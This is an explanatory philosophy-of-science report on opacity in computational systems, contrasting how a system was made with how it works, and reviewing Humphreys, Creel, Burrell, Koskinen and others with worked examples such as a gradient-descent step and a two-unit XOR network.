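# Process opacity and product opacity in computational systems: how a system was made and how it works

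## How a system was made and how it works

A computational system is opaque to a person who lacks important knowledge about it and cannot easily get it. Philosophers of science began studying opacity in the early 2000s, mostly because of computer simulations. With the spread of deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks on data), it has since become a concern in medicine, law and public administration. One scientific example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose detectors register some 600 million collisions a second. Software discards all but about 100 of them. Creel (2020) reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that when physicists there considered using deep learning for this sorting, some called the change "a nightmare", since nobody would be able to reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded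 another.

A computational system can be opaque to someone in two ways. **Process opacity** means they don't know how it was made, that is, who chose what, which code ran and on which data. **Product opacity** means they don't know how the finished system turns its inputs into its outputs.

A company can disclose how a system was made without releasing the system itself, or the reverse. If it publishes a trained network for anyone to download but releases nothing about the training, outsiders have the entire product and know almost nothing about the process. If it instead publishes its whole training recipe, including the data, but keeps the network on its own servers, outsiders know a great deal about the process but can study the product only by sending it inputs and observing the outputs.

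### How people make a neural network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its basic component, the unit or artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is about the simplest version. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum is over a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes the logical operation AND, because the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the same unit computes OR. The wiring is the same in both cases, so finding out what the unit does requires looking at its weights and threshold. Modern networks stack many layers of such units, and the largest have billions of weights.

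Before training starts, people choose an architecture, meaning how many units there are and how they connect. They also choose an objective, usually a loss function, which is a formula whose value is high when the network's outputs are bad. They gather data and set some of it aside for testing. They write code for the learning algorithm or, more often, take it from a public repository.

In deep learning the learning algorithm is nearly always some form of gradient descent. The code gives the weights random starting values, runs a portion of the data through the network and computes the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. This slope is the gradient, and backpropagation is the standard way of computing it, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. Finally the code moves each weight a small step in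 the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a step size that people also choose. The code repeats this with more data, often for millions of steps, until someone stops it.

A network with a single weight shows the whole procedure. Suppose the output is $w$ times the input, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope of the loss is $2 \times (2 - 6) \times 2 = -16$, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is then 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

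A person wrote the update rule and supplied the example, but training set the weight to 3. Because the network has only one weight, anyone can read it and see that the network triples its input. The same rule can produce a billion weights in a larger network, and anyone can inspect each of them, but reading them reveals little about what the network does.

### Which parts are process and which are product

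The paper *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) lists what an expert could examine when a system has caused harm: the source code of the model and of the training process, the architecture, the trained weights, and the training, validation and test datasets. The training code and datasets belong to the process, and the trained weights belong to the product. The architecture belongs to both, since choosing it is part of the process and the resulting structure is part of the product. The process also includes two things not on this list, which leave fewer traces. These are the reasons behind the design choices and the training run itself, meaning the sequence of values the weights took from their random start to their final state.

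Creel draws much the same distinction in a footnote, observing that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. The first is gradient descent, and the second is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out. A person can fully understand gradient descent without knowing what that procedure is.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system that keeps taking in new data and feedback after its release will change the patterns it relies on. Because such a system is never quite finished, it makes sense to treat its weights at a given date as the product and everything up to that date as the process.

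### Four cases

| Case | How it came about | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A sorting program that a person wrote by hand | Clear | Clear |
| A network that people trained by a known recipe | Largely open | Opaque |
| A mathematical proof that an AI system found and a machine checked | Opaque | Checkable |
| A network that an AI system designed | May be opaque | May be opaque |

How the sorting program was made and how it works are both clear, because its author decided on each step and can say what each step is for. Size alone does not make a program opaque. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem (four colours suffice for any flat map) with a program that checked 1,834 graphs and ran for over a month. No human can go through the resulting proof line by line. Yet Duede and Davey (2024) stress in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the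 two mathematicians could in principle have said at any moment which graph the computer was checking and how, because it was checking just as they would have done. Years of unprincipled patches do make hand-written code unclear, a familiar problem in large climate models.

The table's entry "largely open" for the network with a known recipe is contentious. Duede and Davey hold that there is nothing mysterious about training: the procedure is public, and students in a first machine-learning course often have to write their own backpropagation code. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a machine-learning system fixes part of its own program, and that people may be unable to tell which parts of the result came directly from human input, which follow logically from that input, and which came statistically from the data. The two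 positions are compatible if Duede and Davey's claim is about the recipe, which people do know, and the later paper's is about the path from a particular dataset to a particular set of weights. The word "largely" allows for opacity in that path, and later sections discuss how much the path matters.

The proof is an odd entry because it is a text and does not turn inputs into outputs. It is included because a large neural network produced it and nobody can say how, yet a machine can check every step of the text, which Duede and Davey think is enough for mathematical knowledge. A checkable proof can still be unclear, since a mathematician can accept that each line follows from the ones before and have no idea why the proof works. What counts as "process" or "product" also depends on which object one is asking about. The computation inside the neural network falls on the product side for someone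 studying the network, because it is how the network works, but on the process side for someone studying the proof, because it is part of how the proof came about.

The AI-designed network is marked "may be" in both columns because the answer depends on how much of the work AI systems did and what records they left. Genetic programming, an older technique that Creel describes, is a partial precedent. A person sets a task, and the computer assembles many small programs out of random pieces. It runs them all, keeps the ones that do best, swaps parts between them, changes some parts at random, and repeats. The resulting program is often long and unintuitive, and its users may know what general class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing the algorithm. A person still wrote the search procedure, but even that becomes less certain once language models take over some of the design work. Crooked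 Timber's *on humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of llms* (2026), a post on an academic blog, predicts that such models will "actively displace surveyable steps" in design and production.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

The table shows where the opacity lies but not why. The usual starting point for explaining the causes is a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate concealment by a company or state. The second is lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises and the way people reason, which would remain even if the company published everything and every citizen could program.

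Training adjusts a huge number of weights at once to lower one score, and nothing in the score favours an arrangement that a person could put into words. A doctor who diagnoses flu can point to a fever, a cough and an outbreak at the patient's school. A diagnostic network, as Creel describes it, combines hundreds or thousands of tiny factors spread across its units, and there may be no short list of reasons to extract.

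Burrell's definition of opacity is about the product. In a passage quoted in Søgaard (2024), *on the opacity of deep neural networks*, a person who receives a classification has little "concrete sense of how or why" the algorithm reached it from the inputs. But concealment and lack of skill can make the process opaque too. A firm can hide its training data as easily as its weights, and a layperson will struggle to understand a training script as much as the network it produces. It is harder to say whether the mismatch also applies to the process, and much of the later dispute about deep learning is about this question.

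According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell distinguished the sources of opacity because each calls for a different remedy. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2026) proposes remedies for the same three kinds. For real technical complexity, he recommends whatever partial disclosure is possible, such as what data went in and how often the system errs. For a lack of technical skill, he recommends expert interpreters, and for secrecy, someone with the standing to ask whether the reason given for it is valid.

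His main example is nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the tool. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, and fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. These figures are alarming even to someone who doesn't understand the model, and the company had them all along. In March 2026, a federal court had to order UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents on the system.

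In practice, the sources of opacity also mix. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations use technical opacity as cover for withholding information they could disclose and others could understand, including the system's objective, the features it relies on and its input data. Most of this information concerns the process, while the excuse that nobody can really explain the model concerns the product. Even genuine product opacity is therefore no reason to withhold how a system was made. Cofone and Strandburg add that designers sometimes pick a technically opaque system when a transparent one would do nearly as well, so product opacity can itself result from a design choice.

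Creel sets aside opacity caused by concealment or lack of skill and concentrates on the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. The following sections mostly do the same, because the philosophically difficult cases are those in which even the makers lack the relevant knowledge. A trade secret is opaque to the public, but somebody at the company knows it.

### A clash of terms

The word "process" has several incompatible senses in the literature. A useful example to keep in mind is a bank that scores loan applications with a neural network.

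Paul Humphreys, whose work on simulation began the philosophical debate, used "process" to mean the computation. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes his 2004 wording, "the process between model inputs and outputs". In the bank's case, that process is the arithmetic that turns one applicant's figures into a score, and it is opaque if someone cannot follow it. This report calls that *product* opacity. The terms are easy to confuse because Humphreys's "opaque process" sounds like process opacity but means nearly the opposite.

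Creel's section "Structural Transparency: Process Knowledge" covers one of her three forms of transparency, which is knowledge of how a program's code brings about the algorithm it carries out. For the bank, this would be knowledge of how the lines of code and the units of the network combine to produce a score. This knowledge, too, is mostly about the product, although one can ask the same question about the training code.

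British regulators use the word "process" in yet another way. In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data-protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, jointly issued *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance for organisations. Its section *What goes into an explanation?* contrasts process-based explanations, which cover the governance of a system across its design and deployment, with outcome-based explanations, which cover one particular decision. The guidance is not a statutory code, according to a 2020 notice of the same title from the Society for Computers and Law, and it has been under review since a new data act became law in June 2025.

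This distinction partly overlaps with the one between process and product opacity. Under the heading of data, for instance, the bank's process-based explanation would cover what training data it collected and from where, and its outcome-based explanation would cover which data about this applicant went into this score. But under the guidance, process also includes how staff use the scores long after training has ended. Outcome-based explanations deal with single decisions, whereas product opacity concerns the system's workings in general. Process-based explanations are also meant to show that the bank behaved responsibly, so a bank could supply an excellent one even if nobody knew how the training data had led to the system's weights.

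The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* uses "process" more broadly still, to mean an entire simulation study, from choosing a model through doing the calculation to interpreting the results.

From here on, "process opacity" means not knowing how a system was made: its design choices, learning algorithm, code, data and training run. "Product opacity" means not knowing how the finished system turns inputs into outputs. For the bank, the process ends when the weights are fixed, and the finished product generates every score after that. This report uses "epistemic opacity" only for Humphreys's concept, which he defined relative to a particular knower at a particular time.

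## Humphreys: opacity depends on who is trying to know

Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) was a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia. His 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* dealt with computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how a system would change over time. He thought people understand a traditional model by breaking the path from its inputs to its outputs into steps, each acceptable both by itself and together with the others. A student can do this with a page of algebra, but many simulations take too many steps, too fast, for anyone to do the same. Humphreys called the relation between their initial and final states epistemically opaque because most of the steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*).

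He gave a general definition a few years later, in a reply to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who doubted that simulations raise new philosophical problems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008, in print 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process.

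### The clauses of the definition

Beisbart tests the definition on HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. In one application, the model's average sea level rose by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100.

The process here is the program as it ran to produce the 0.44. Humphreys insisted that code in a file is not yet a simulation, so a scientist could know every line of HadCM3 and still find the process opaque. But his definition is not limited to simulations, which he compared with proofs and scientific instruments. It covers part of process opacity if the process is a network's training run, and product opacity if the process is the calculation that takes the trained network from an input to an output.

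Because the definition refers to X, a program can be opaque only relative to someone. A short payroll program may be opaque to the clerk who uses it and transparent to the programmer who wrote it. The time matters because people learn and forget. The clerk may take a programming course, and the programmer may have forgotten how the code works ten years later.

Because the definition says "all", a process is opaque to X if X does not know even one relevant element. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys says only that this varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may regard a step as part of the justification while another considers it too trivial to count.

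### Essential opacity

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. The payroll program is not essentially opaque to the clerk, who could learn how it works by taking a course. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science had been essentially opaque to humans since the mid-1940s, when scientists began running their calculations on electronic computers.

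Anyone could redo any one of HadCM3's additions with a pencil, but nobody can know all of them. The fastest supercomputers perform $10^{18}$ arithmetical operations in about a second. A person who checked one operation per second without a break would need some 32 billion years to check them all. Eight billion people sharing the work could finish in about four years, but each of them would know only a tiny part of the process.

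One could object that a human with enough time and patience could in principle work through any simulation, and the philosopher Manfred Stöckler had written almost exactly that. Humphreys dismissed such claims as fantasy because he thought philosophy of science should be about what scientists can do in practice. "Impossible, given the nature of X" therefore has to cover how fast people can work and how long they live, as well as how intelligent they are. He also granted that there are exceptions. People worked out the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation and Conway's Game of Life by hand.

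### Science without humans at the centre

Humphreys's larger claim was that computational science pushes "humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". With a few exceptions, philosophers had treated science as something humans do and know. He thought this view was no longer adequate for a growing number of fields, because they now had superior non-human authorities. The resulting problem, which he called the anthropocentric predicament, is how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

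Humphreys distinguished two scenarios. In the hybrid scenario, machines do part of the science but humans still have to work with it, so simulation designers must balance what suits the computer against what suits its users. Climate modellers, for example, turn billions of numbers into maps and averages so that people can use the results. In the automated scenario, machines do all the science, and human cognitive abilities no longer constrain the form of theories and results. Humphreys found automated science more philosophically interesting, but he wrote only about hybrid science, which he expected in the near term. His article is an early statement of the worry that research might go on without human understanding, which AI-automated development now raises for AI research itself.

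Humphreys's later writings apply the worry to machine learning. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) reports that he came to think deep networks build their own representations, which may refer to aspects of the world that people cannot interpret. Hybrid science depends on translating a machine's results into terms scientists use, and this translation may fail for such networks.

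Ratti finds this too pessimistic. In cancer genomics, large machine-learning models are too complex for biologists to turn into an account of the mechanism behind a tumour, but they can still sort tumours into types, which biologists can compare with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people still decide what data to use, how to measure performance and which errors matter most, although he concedes that relying on such models makes biologists focus somewhat less on explanation and more on prediction. His point about human decisions is a good reply for hybrid science, but it has little force against the automated scenario, where machines would make those decisions too.

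### Which elements are relevant?

Beisbart mainly objects that the definition is unclear in two places. It does not specify whether knowing an element means knowing that it exists, what it does in the computation, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Creel's three forms of transparency are one way to separate kinds of knowledge that Humphreys does not distinguish. The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant, and here Beisbart sees a dilemma.

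A computation can be divided coarsely or finely. If the HadCM3 run is divided into eleven simulated decades, each decade is plainly relevant, but a scientist can look up the state of the model at the end of each one, so the run is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant, just as an astronomer may not need to know every detail of a telescope. The run isn't opaque on this division either, because the unknown elements don't matter. Making relevance depend on X's interests would not help, since processes would then be transparent to anyone who didn't care about them.

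The best answer on Humphreys's behalf comes from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose 2018 proposal Beisbart discusses. They treat a simulation as a long argument from the model's assumptions to its results, and call it opaque to X if X cannot survey all the steps of that argument. On this account, knowing a step means checking that it is correct. The dilemma disappears because it doesn't matter how one divides the run. A simulated decade is as impossible to check by hand as the whole century. The proposal also fits Humphreys's remark that no human can "examine and justify every element" of such a computation.

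Beisbart accepts that this removes the unclarity but thinks the result is too narrow. It turns opacity into the familiar problem of verification, or checking that a program solves its equations correctly, which modellers handle with tests. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see how the computations connect, or know what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. For Beisbart, a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

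On this view it's fairly easy to *know* why HadCM3 gave 0.44 metres. The starting conditions and the model's equations lead to that figure, and tests give good reason to think the program solved the equations properly. It is much harder to *understand* the result, because that would involve predicting, without another run, roughly how the figure would change if the modellers represented clouds differently.

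Humphreys could accept most of this. He had already written in 2004 that opacity can bring a loss of understanding, and that leaving out details sometimes improves understanding. In 2008 he quoted the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would yield only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Susan's case does show that a definition in terms of known elements leaves something out, because she has removed opacity in Humphreys's sense and still lacks what most scientists would want.

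### Degrees of opacity

San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity is better understood as a matter of degree, though philosophers have mostly treated it as all-or-nothing. A person can know more about a process at one time than at another, two people can know different amounts about it, and one process can be harder to follow than another. On this view, essential opacity is a lower limit. An agent can make a process less opaque by learning more about it, but the agent's nature prevents the opacity from reaching zero.

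So far Humphreys has no reason to disagree, since he pointed out in a footnote that readers could easily define partial and full opacity for themselves. But San Pedro also claims that people can sometimes get rid of a simulation's opacity altogether. His example is a pendulum of length $L$ that swings through an angle $\theta$ under gravity $g$:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

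For large swings, physicists normally have a computer solve this equation numerically, in many small time steps. For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$ (the difference is about half a per cent at 10 degrees, though about 21 per cent at 60). If one replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, the equation has a simple solution that a student can derive on paper, where $\theta_0$ is the angle from which the pendulum starts:

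$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cos\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}\,t\right)$$

An expert who knows this trick has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, so San Pedro concludes that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque.

San Pedro considers two replies open to Humphreys. The first is that a solution worked out on paper is no longer a computer simulation. Humphreys said that opacity would vanish if scientists found such solutions for their models, so the pendulum example supports him. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can also refer to the whole practice of choosing, simplifying and solving a model, and that computing a table of values from the cosine formula differs from solving the original equation only in the number of steps. The second reply is that the opacity has moved into the expert's judgement about when the simplification is safe, which may itself be hard to examine.

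The first reply is stronger, because the expert has replaced the numerical solution for large swings with a different process, and the original is as hard to follow as before. San Pedro's answer does show how much depends on the number of steps, which is a matter of degree. But he doesn't claim that experts can do the same for simulations of complex systems, and nobody has such a shortcut for HadCM3.

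### Opacity that does not come from the knower

Humphreys explains essential opacity by the limits of the person trying to know. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that an agent's limitations cannot explain some opacity in simulations and machine learning, because it does not arise from them or respond to changes in them. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

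A lost record is a possible illustration. When many processors add up numbers in parallel, the order in which their partial sums arrive can change how the computer rounds the total. If the machine keeps no log of that order, nobody can find it out afterwards, however intelligent or well trained they are.

Humphreys's ordinary definition covers this case because it concerns only what X does not know, whatever the cause. His essential definition fits less well. He could say that a being able to watch every processor and remember everything would have known the order, so X's ignorance is due to human nature after all. But by that standard, almost any ignorance would count as a limit of human nature. Alvarado's objection is strongest as a point about remedies, because a log would help here and a better-informed X would not.

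*Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* instead attributes opacity to developers who neglect good software engineering and end up with programs that are hard to maintain. Tidy code does not make a run shorter, and Humphreys's claim was about the run. But if Beisbart is right that understanding matters more than checking every step, better engineering could remove much of the opacity that troubles scientists in practice.

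### Who X can be

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a "cognitive agent", which could be any of several kinds. Beisbart suggests that people who call a simulation opaque without naming an agent mean that it is opaque to a human being or scientist of average ability. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, distinguish a fundamental opacity from contingent kinds that people might overcome. Beisbart notes that they define the fundamental kind by generalising over agents.

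Opacity depends greatly on whether X is one person or a group. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had large mathematical tables made by dividing the arithmetic among many human computers. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* recounts Charles Babbage's later description of the scheme, in which each computer needed to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could in principle check them all. The process was therefore opaque to each computer but transparent to the mathematician.

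Modern research teams often have nobody in the mathematician's position. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that when no individual researcher can fully justify a result, either only the group knows it or individuals know it partly on trust. Susann Wagenknecht added in 2014 that this dependence on others is sometimes opaque, meaning that a scientist lacks the expertise even to check a colleague's contribution. A biologist may be unable to judge the statistics in her own paper, but her statistician colleague can, so someone still understands each part of the work.

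Humphreys saw that deep networks resemble simulations, in that no group of humans can follow the computation in either, but said that the sources of opacity were "very different". His comparison should also distinguish the parts of a program from the steps of a run. Somebody can still account for every part of a hand-written simulation, such as its treatment of clouds, even though nobody can follow all the steps of a run. A deep network may have parts, such as a given group of weights, that no human can account for.

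X might also be a machine. A computer could store and check every step of a simulation, and Humphreys's later work sketches a notion of machine knowledge. If storing and checking the steps counts as knowing them, a process can be essentially opaque to all humans and transparent to a computer. People would then face the anthropocentric predicament again, because they would have to decide whether to trust the computer's results.

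### Koskinen on trust in science

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI breaks the arrangement that Hardwig and Wagenknecht described. Social epistemologists, who study how people acquire knowledge together, mostly agree that scientists have to trust one another because they cannot check everything, and that this trust is reasonable only because training, peer review and record-keeping support it. Trust differs from mere reliance, such as a climber's reliance on her rope, because only a person can take responsibility and so only a person can betray someone. Scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as someone they trust does and can answer for it.

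According to Koskinen, nobody can do this for an essentially opaque AI system, including its developers, so the chain of trust ends at something that cannot be trusted in the relevant sense. She describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues made a colourful printed patch that caused image classifiers to label almost any scene containing it a toaster. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler error. Koskinen exempts cases where AI only suggests hypotheses that scientists then test by other means.

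Koskinen bases this argument on Humphreys's essential opacity, which is too weak to support it. Climate simulations were essentially opaque long before deep learning, yet somebody could still account for each of their parts. Her argument needs the stronger claim that there are parts no human can account for, and that claim is much better supported for deep networks than for hand-written simulations.

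One way to avoid opacity would be to change X, the agent. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that a person and a tool can form one extended agent, and that the person need not monitor the tool, just as people don't monitor their own memory. Koskinen objects that a scientist using a familiar instrument can explain it or turn to someone who can, which is impossible with an opaque network. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) instead argues that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, produces scientific knowledge, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that such knowledge need not belong to individuals. Even if that is correct, the opacity remains, because knowing a protein's structure is different from knowing how AlphaFold predicted it.

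The most direct reply is Peters's *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024). Peters points out that much AI-based science uses simple, transparent models, which often perform as well as complex ones. He also denies that taking responsibility for something requires understanding it fully. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they don't know what went on in the child's brain. Scientists' minds are opaque even to the scientists themselves, so if full understanding were necessary, nobody could trust a scientist either. Peters proposes a weaker condition, under which developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

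In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters reports Koskinen's answer that moral or legal responsibility differs from the informed responsibility that science requires. A researcher who classifies data must be able to explain the criteria on request. This deals with the example of the parents, who pay for the broken window but don't vouch for what the child says. The comparison with human minds is harder to dismiss. Peters describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a brain scan and citing her training and record. None of this reveals what went on in her head, and tools that highlight the features behind a network's output can offer similar support. Peters admits these tools still have a long way to go, and suggests treating trust as a matter of degree.

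The radiologist's plaques are persuasive because a colleague can look at the same scan and disagree. Peters's comparison holds when a network's output comes with evidence of that sort. Without such evidence, as when a network has classified millions of images that nobody will ever look at, scientists have to rely on his weaker condition. That condition is mostly about how developers designed, tested and supervised the system, so it can support trust only as far as people know how the system was made.

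## Creel: three forms of transparency

Humphreys wrote in 2004 that when a computation is essentially opaque, so that nobody can follow it, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve the model by trial and error. Creel thinks he gave up too early. She argues that scientists, programmers and the public have good reason for wanting to understand the systems they depend on. Many scientific explanations identify the parts of a mechanism and how they affect one another, and a black box reveals neither. Transparency also makes it easier to find artifacts, meaning unwanted results that come from the system itself. Scientists can often check a computed result only by looking at how the system produced it.

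She therefore splits transparency into three forms, so that people can pursue one even when they can't have all three. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on its actual hardware and data. The scheme resembles the vision scientist David Marr's approach to perception, which treats a system's algorithm and its hardware as separate levels of description.

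### Kludges, coding errors and cosmic rays

Creel's example of functional opacity is the climate model. It combines many smaller models of the air, the oceans, clouds, sea ice and vegetation, and programmers keep adding more and adjusting the rest to fit. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, connect the resulting opacity with kludges, local fixes that make a program work but have no theoretical basis. Creel compares a kludge to a patch on a tyre. The modellers can write down the official algorithm, but after enough kludges the program carries out a slightly different one that no simple rule describes.

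Lenhard and Winsberg were mainly interested in how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. They argue that the parts of a climate model interact so much that finding this out is extremely difficult or even impossible. *Fixing high ECS models* gives a recent example. Several models in the latest report of the UN's climate panel had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) outside the consensus range, and the paper says that understanding why is "no easy task". But O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that modellers do succeed in diagnosing errors, and suggests that they have a tacit working knowledge of how their models behave. If so, kludges make a model harder to understand, but not impossible.

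The case of structural opacity comes from cosmology. The Dark Energy Survey maps galaxies to study why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler and colleagues, 2017) describes two independent programs, or pipelines, that implement the survey's mathematical model. To calculate how matter clumps together, one uses a standard package named CAMB and the other uses a rival package named CLASS. Early comparisons of the pipelines uncovered coding errors, and later ones dealt with subtler matters, such as the accuracy of numerical integration. To track down disagreements, the team compared intermediate results and varied the model's 27 parameters one at a time. By the end, the pipelines differed by far less than the survey's statistical error.

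Creel describes this as a comparison of CLASS with CAMB, although the team compared the larger pipelines built around them. Her point still holds, because skilled people had missed the errors even though they could read every line of their own code and knew which model they meant to compute. However, this method would miss an error in the published formula that CAMB and CLASS both use for the clumping of matter on small scales, because the two pipelines would agree on the wrong answer.

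Run opacity can arise even when the algorithm and the code are clear. For example, balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that altitude, cosmic rays can strike the electronics and flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Reading the program does not reveal the fault, because the code is unchanged. Finding it requires knowledge of the hardware and of the data it held during that run.

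Balloon teams therefore use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair the ones that happen. *Probing Cosmic Inflation with the LiteBIRD Cosmic Microwave Background Polarization Survey* (2022) describes a similar design for LiteBIRD, a planned space telescope. Its electronics include error-correcting codes and triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and the system uses the majority result. This makes the results more reliable but doesn't by itself provide run transparency. Unless the circuit also logs each disagreement, the system can discard a wrong result without anyone learning that a bit flipped.

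Input data can cause run opacity too. Some American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based partly on the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the scores will be skewed, and a defendant can't see this in the algorithm or the code. Creel says that to see the skew, one has to know how the data was collected and how the software uses it.

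### A network small enough to know completely

All three forms are attainable for a small enough network. Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. One threshold unit of the kind Rosenblatt described can't compute it. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. The unit must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be greater than $\theta$. Their sum is then also greater than $\theta$, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

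Two units are enough. The first is the same AND unit as before, with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The second has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the first unit's output with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | First unit's sum | First unit's output | Second unit's sum | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
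| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The table gives functional transparency because it covers every possible input and so proves that the network computes XOR. Structural transparency comes from knowing that the second unit would compute OR on its own, and that the first unit cancels the second unit's response when both inputs are 1. Run transparency requires the actual sums from a particular occasion. Suppose a cosmic ray flips the first unit's output from 1 to 0 while both inputs are 1. The second unit's sum is then 2, and the network wrongly outputs 1. The weights are unchanged, so inspecting them afterwards would not reveal the error.

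### Why following every step is not enough

The table is what Humphreys had in mind when he described understanding a computation by going through its steps. In 2004 he wrote that a process too fast for humans to follow would become transparent if one could slow it enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that the problem is size and complexity, not speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs. A slowed-down run of a large, complex program can still last longer than a lifetime.

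Networks quickly become too large for a person to trace by hand. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 31,700 years to use each of a trillion weights once, which would trace the path from one input to one output.

Creel's second objection is that one path reveals little about a whole system. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had proposed calling a model transparent if a person can step through all the calculations behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel replies that a very complicated program may have one trivial path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and following it doesn't make the program transparent. Following every path is usually impossible. The XOR network has four possible inputs, but a network that reads black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. A person needs a map of the parts and how they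 work together to predict how the program will treat untried inputs.

Finally, a complete trace can leave out what people most want to know. Someone can compute every unit's response to a new picture in a small image-recognition network, and so predict the classification, without knowing why the network got the picture right or how much each unit contributed. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation, can be in the same position.

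These objections count against tracing more than against Humphreys's definition. His later version requires knowledge of all the relevant elements of a process, and he could count the way the steps combine as one of them. Creel treats his two accounts as equivalent because he continued to explain the later one in terms of steps. Her reading is fair to what he wrote, but he could still accept most of her criticism.

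### Do the three forms come apart?

Creel claims that a person can have any of the three forms without the others. For example, a network can compute XOR with two units, or with three if one computes OR, another computes AND, and the third subtracts the AND result from the OR result. Someone may therefore know that a network computes XOR without knowing how. Someone with a record of one run, with inputs of 1 and 1 and an output of 0, knows what happened in that run, but a network that always outputs 0 would have given the same result.

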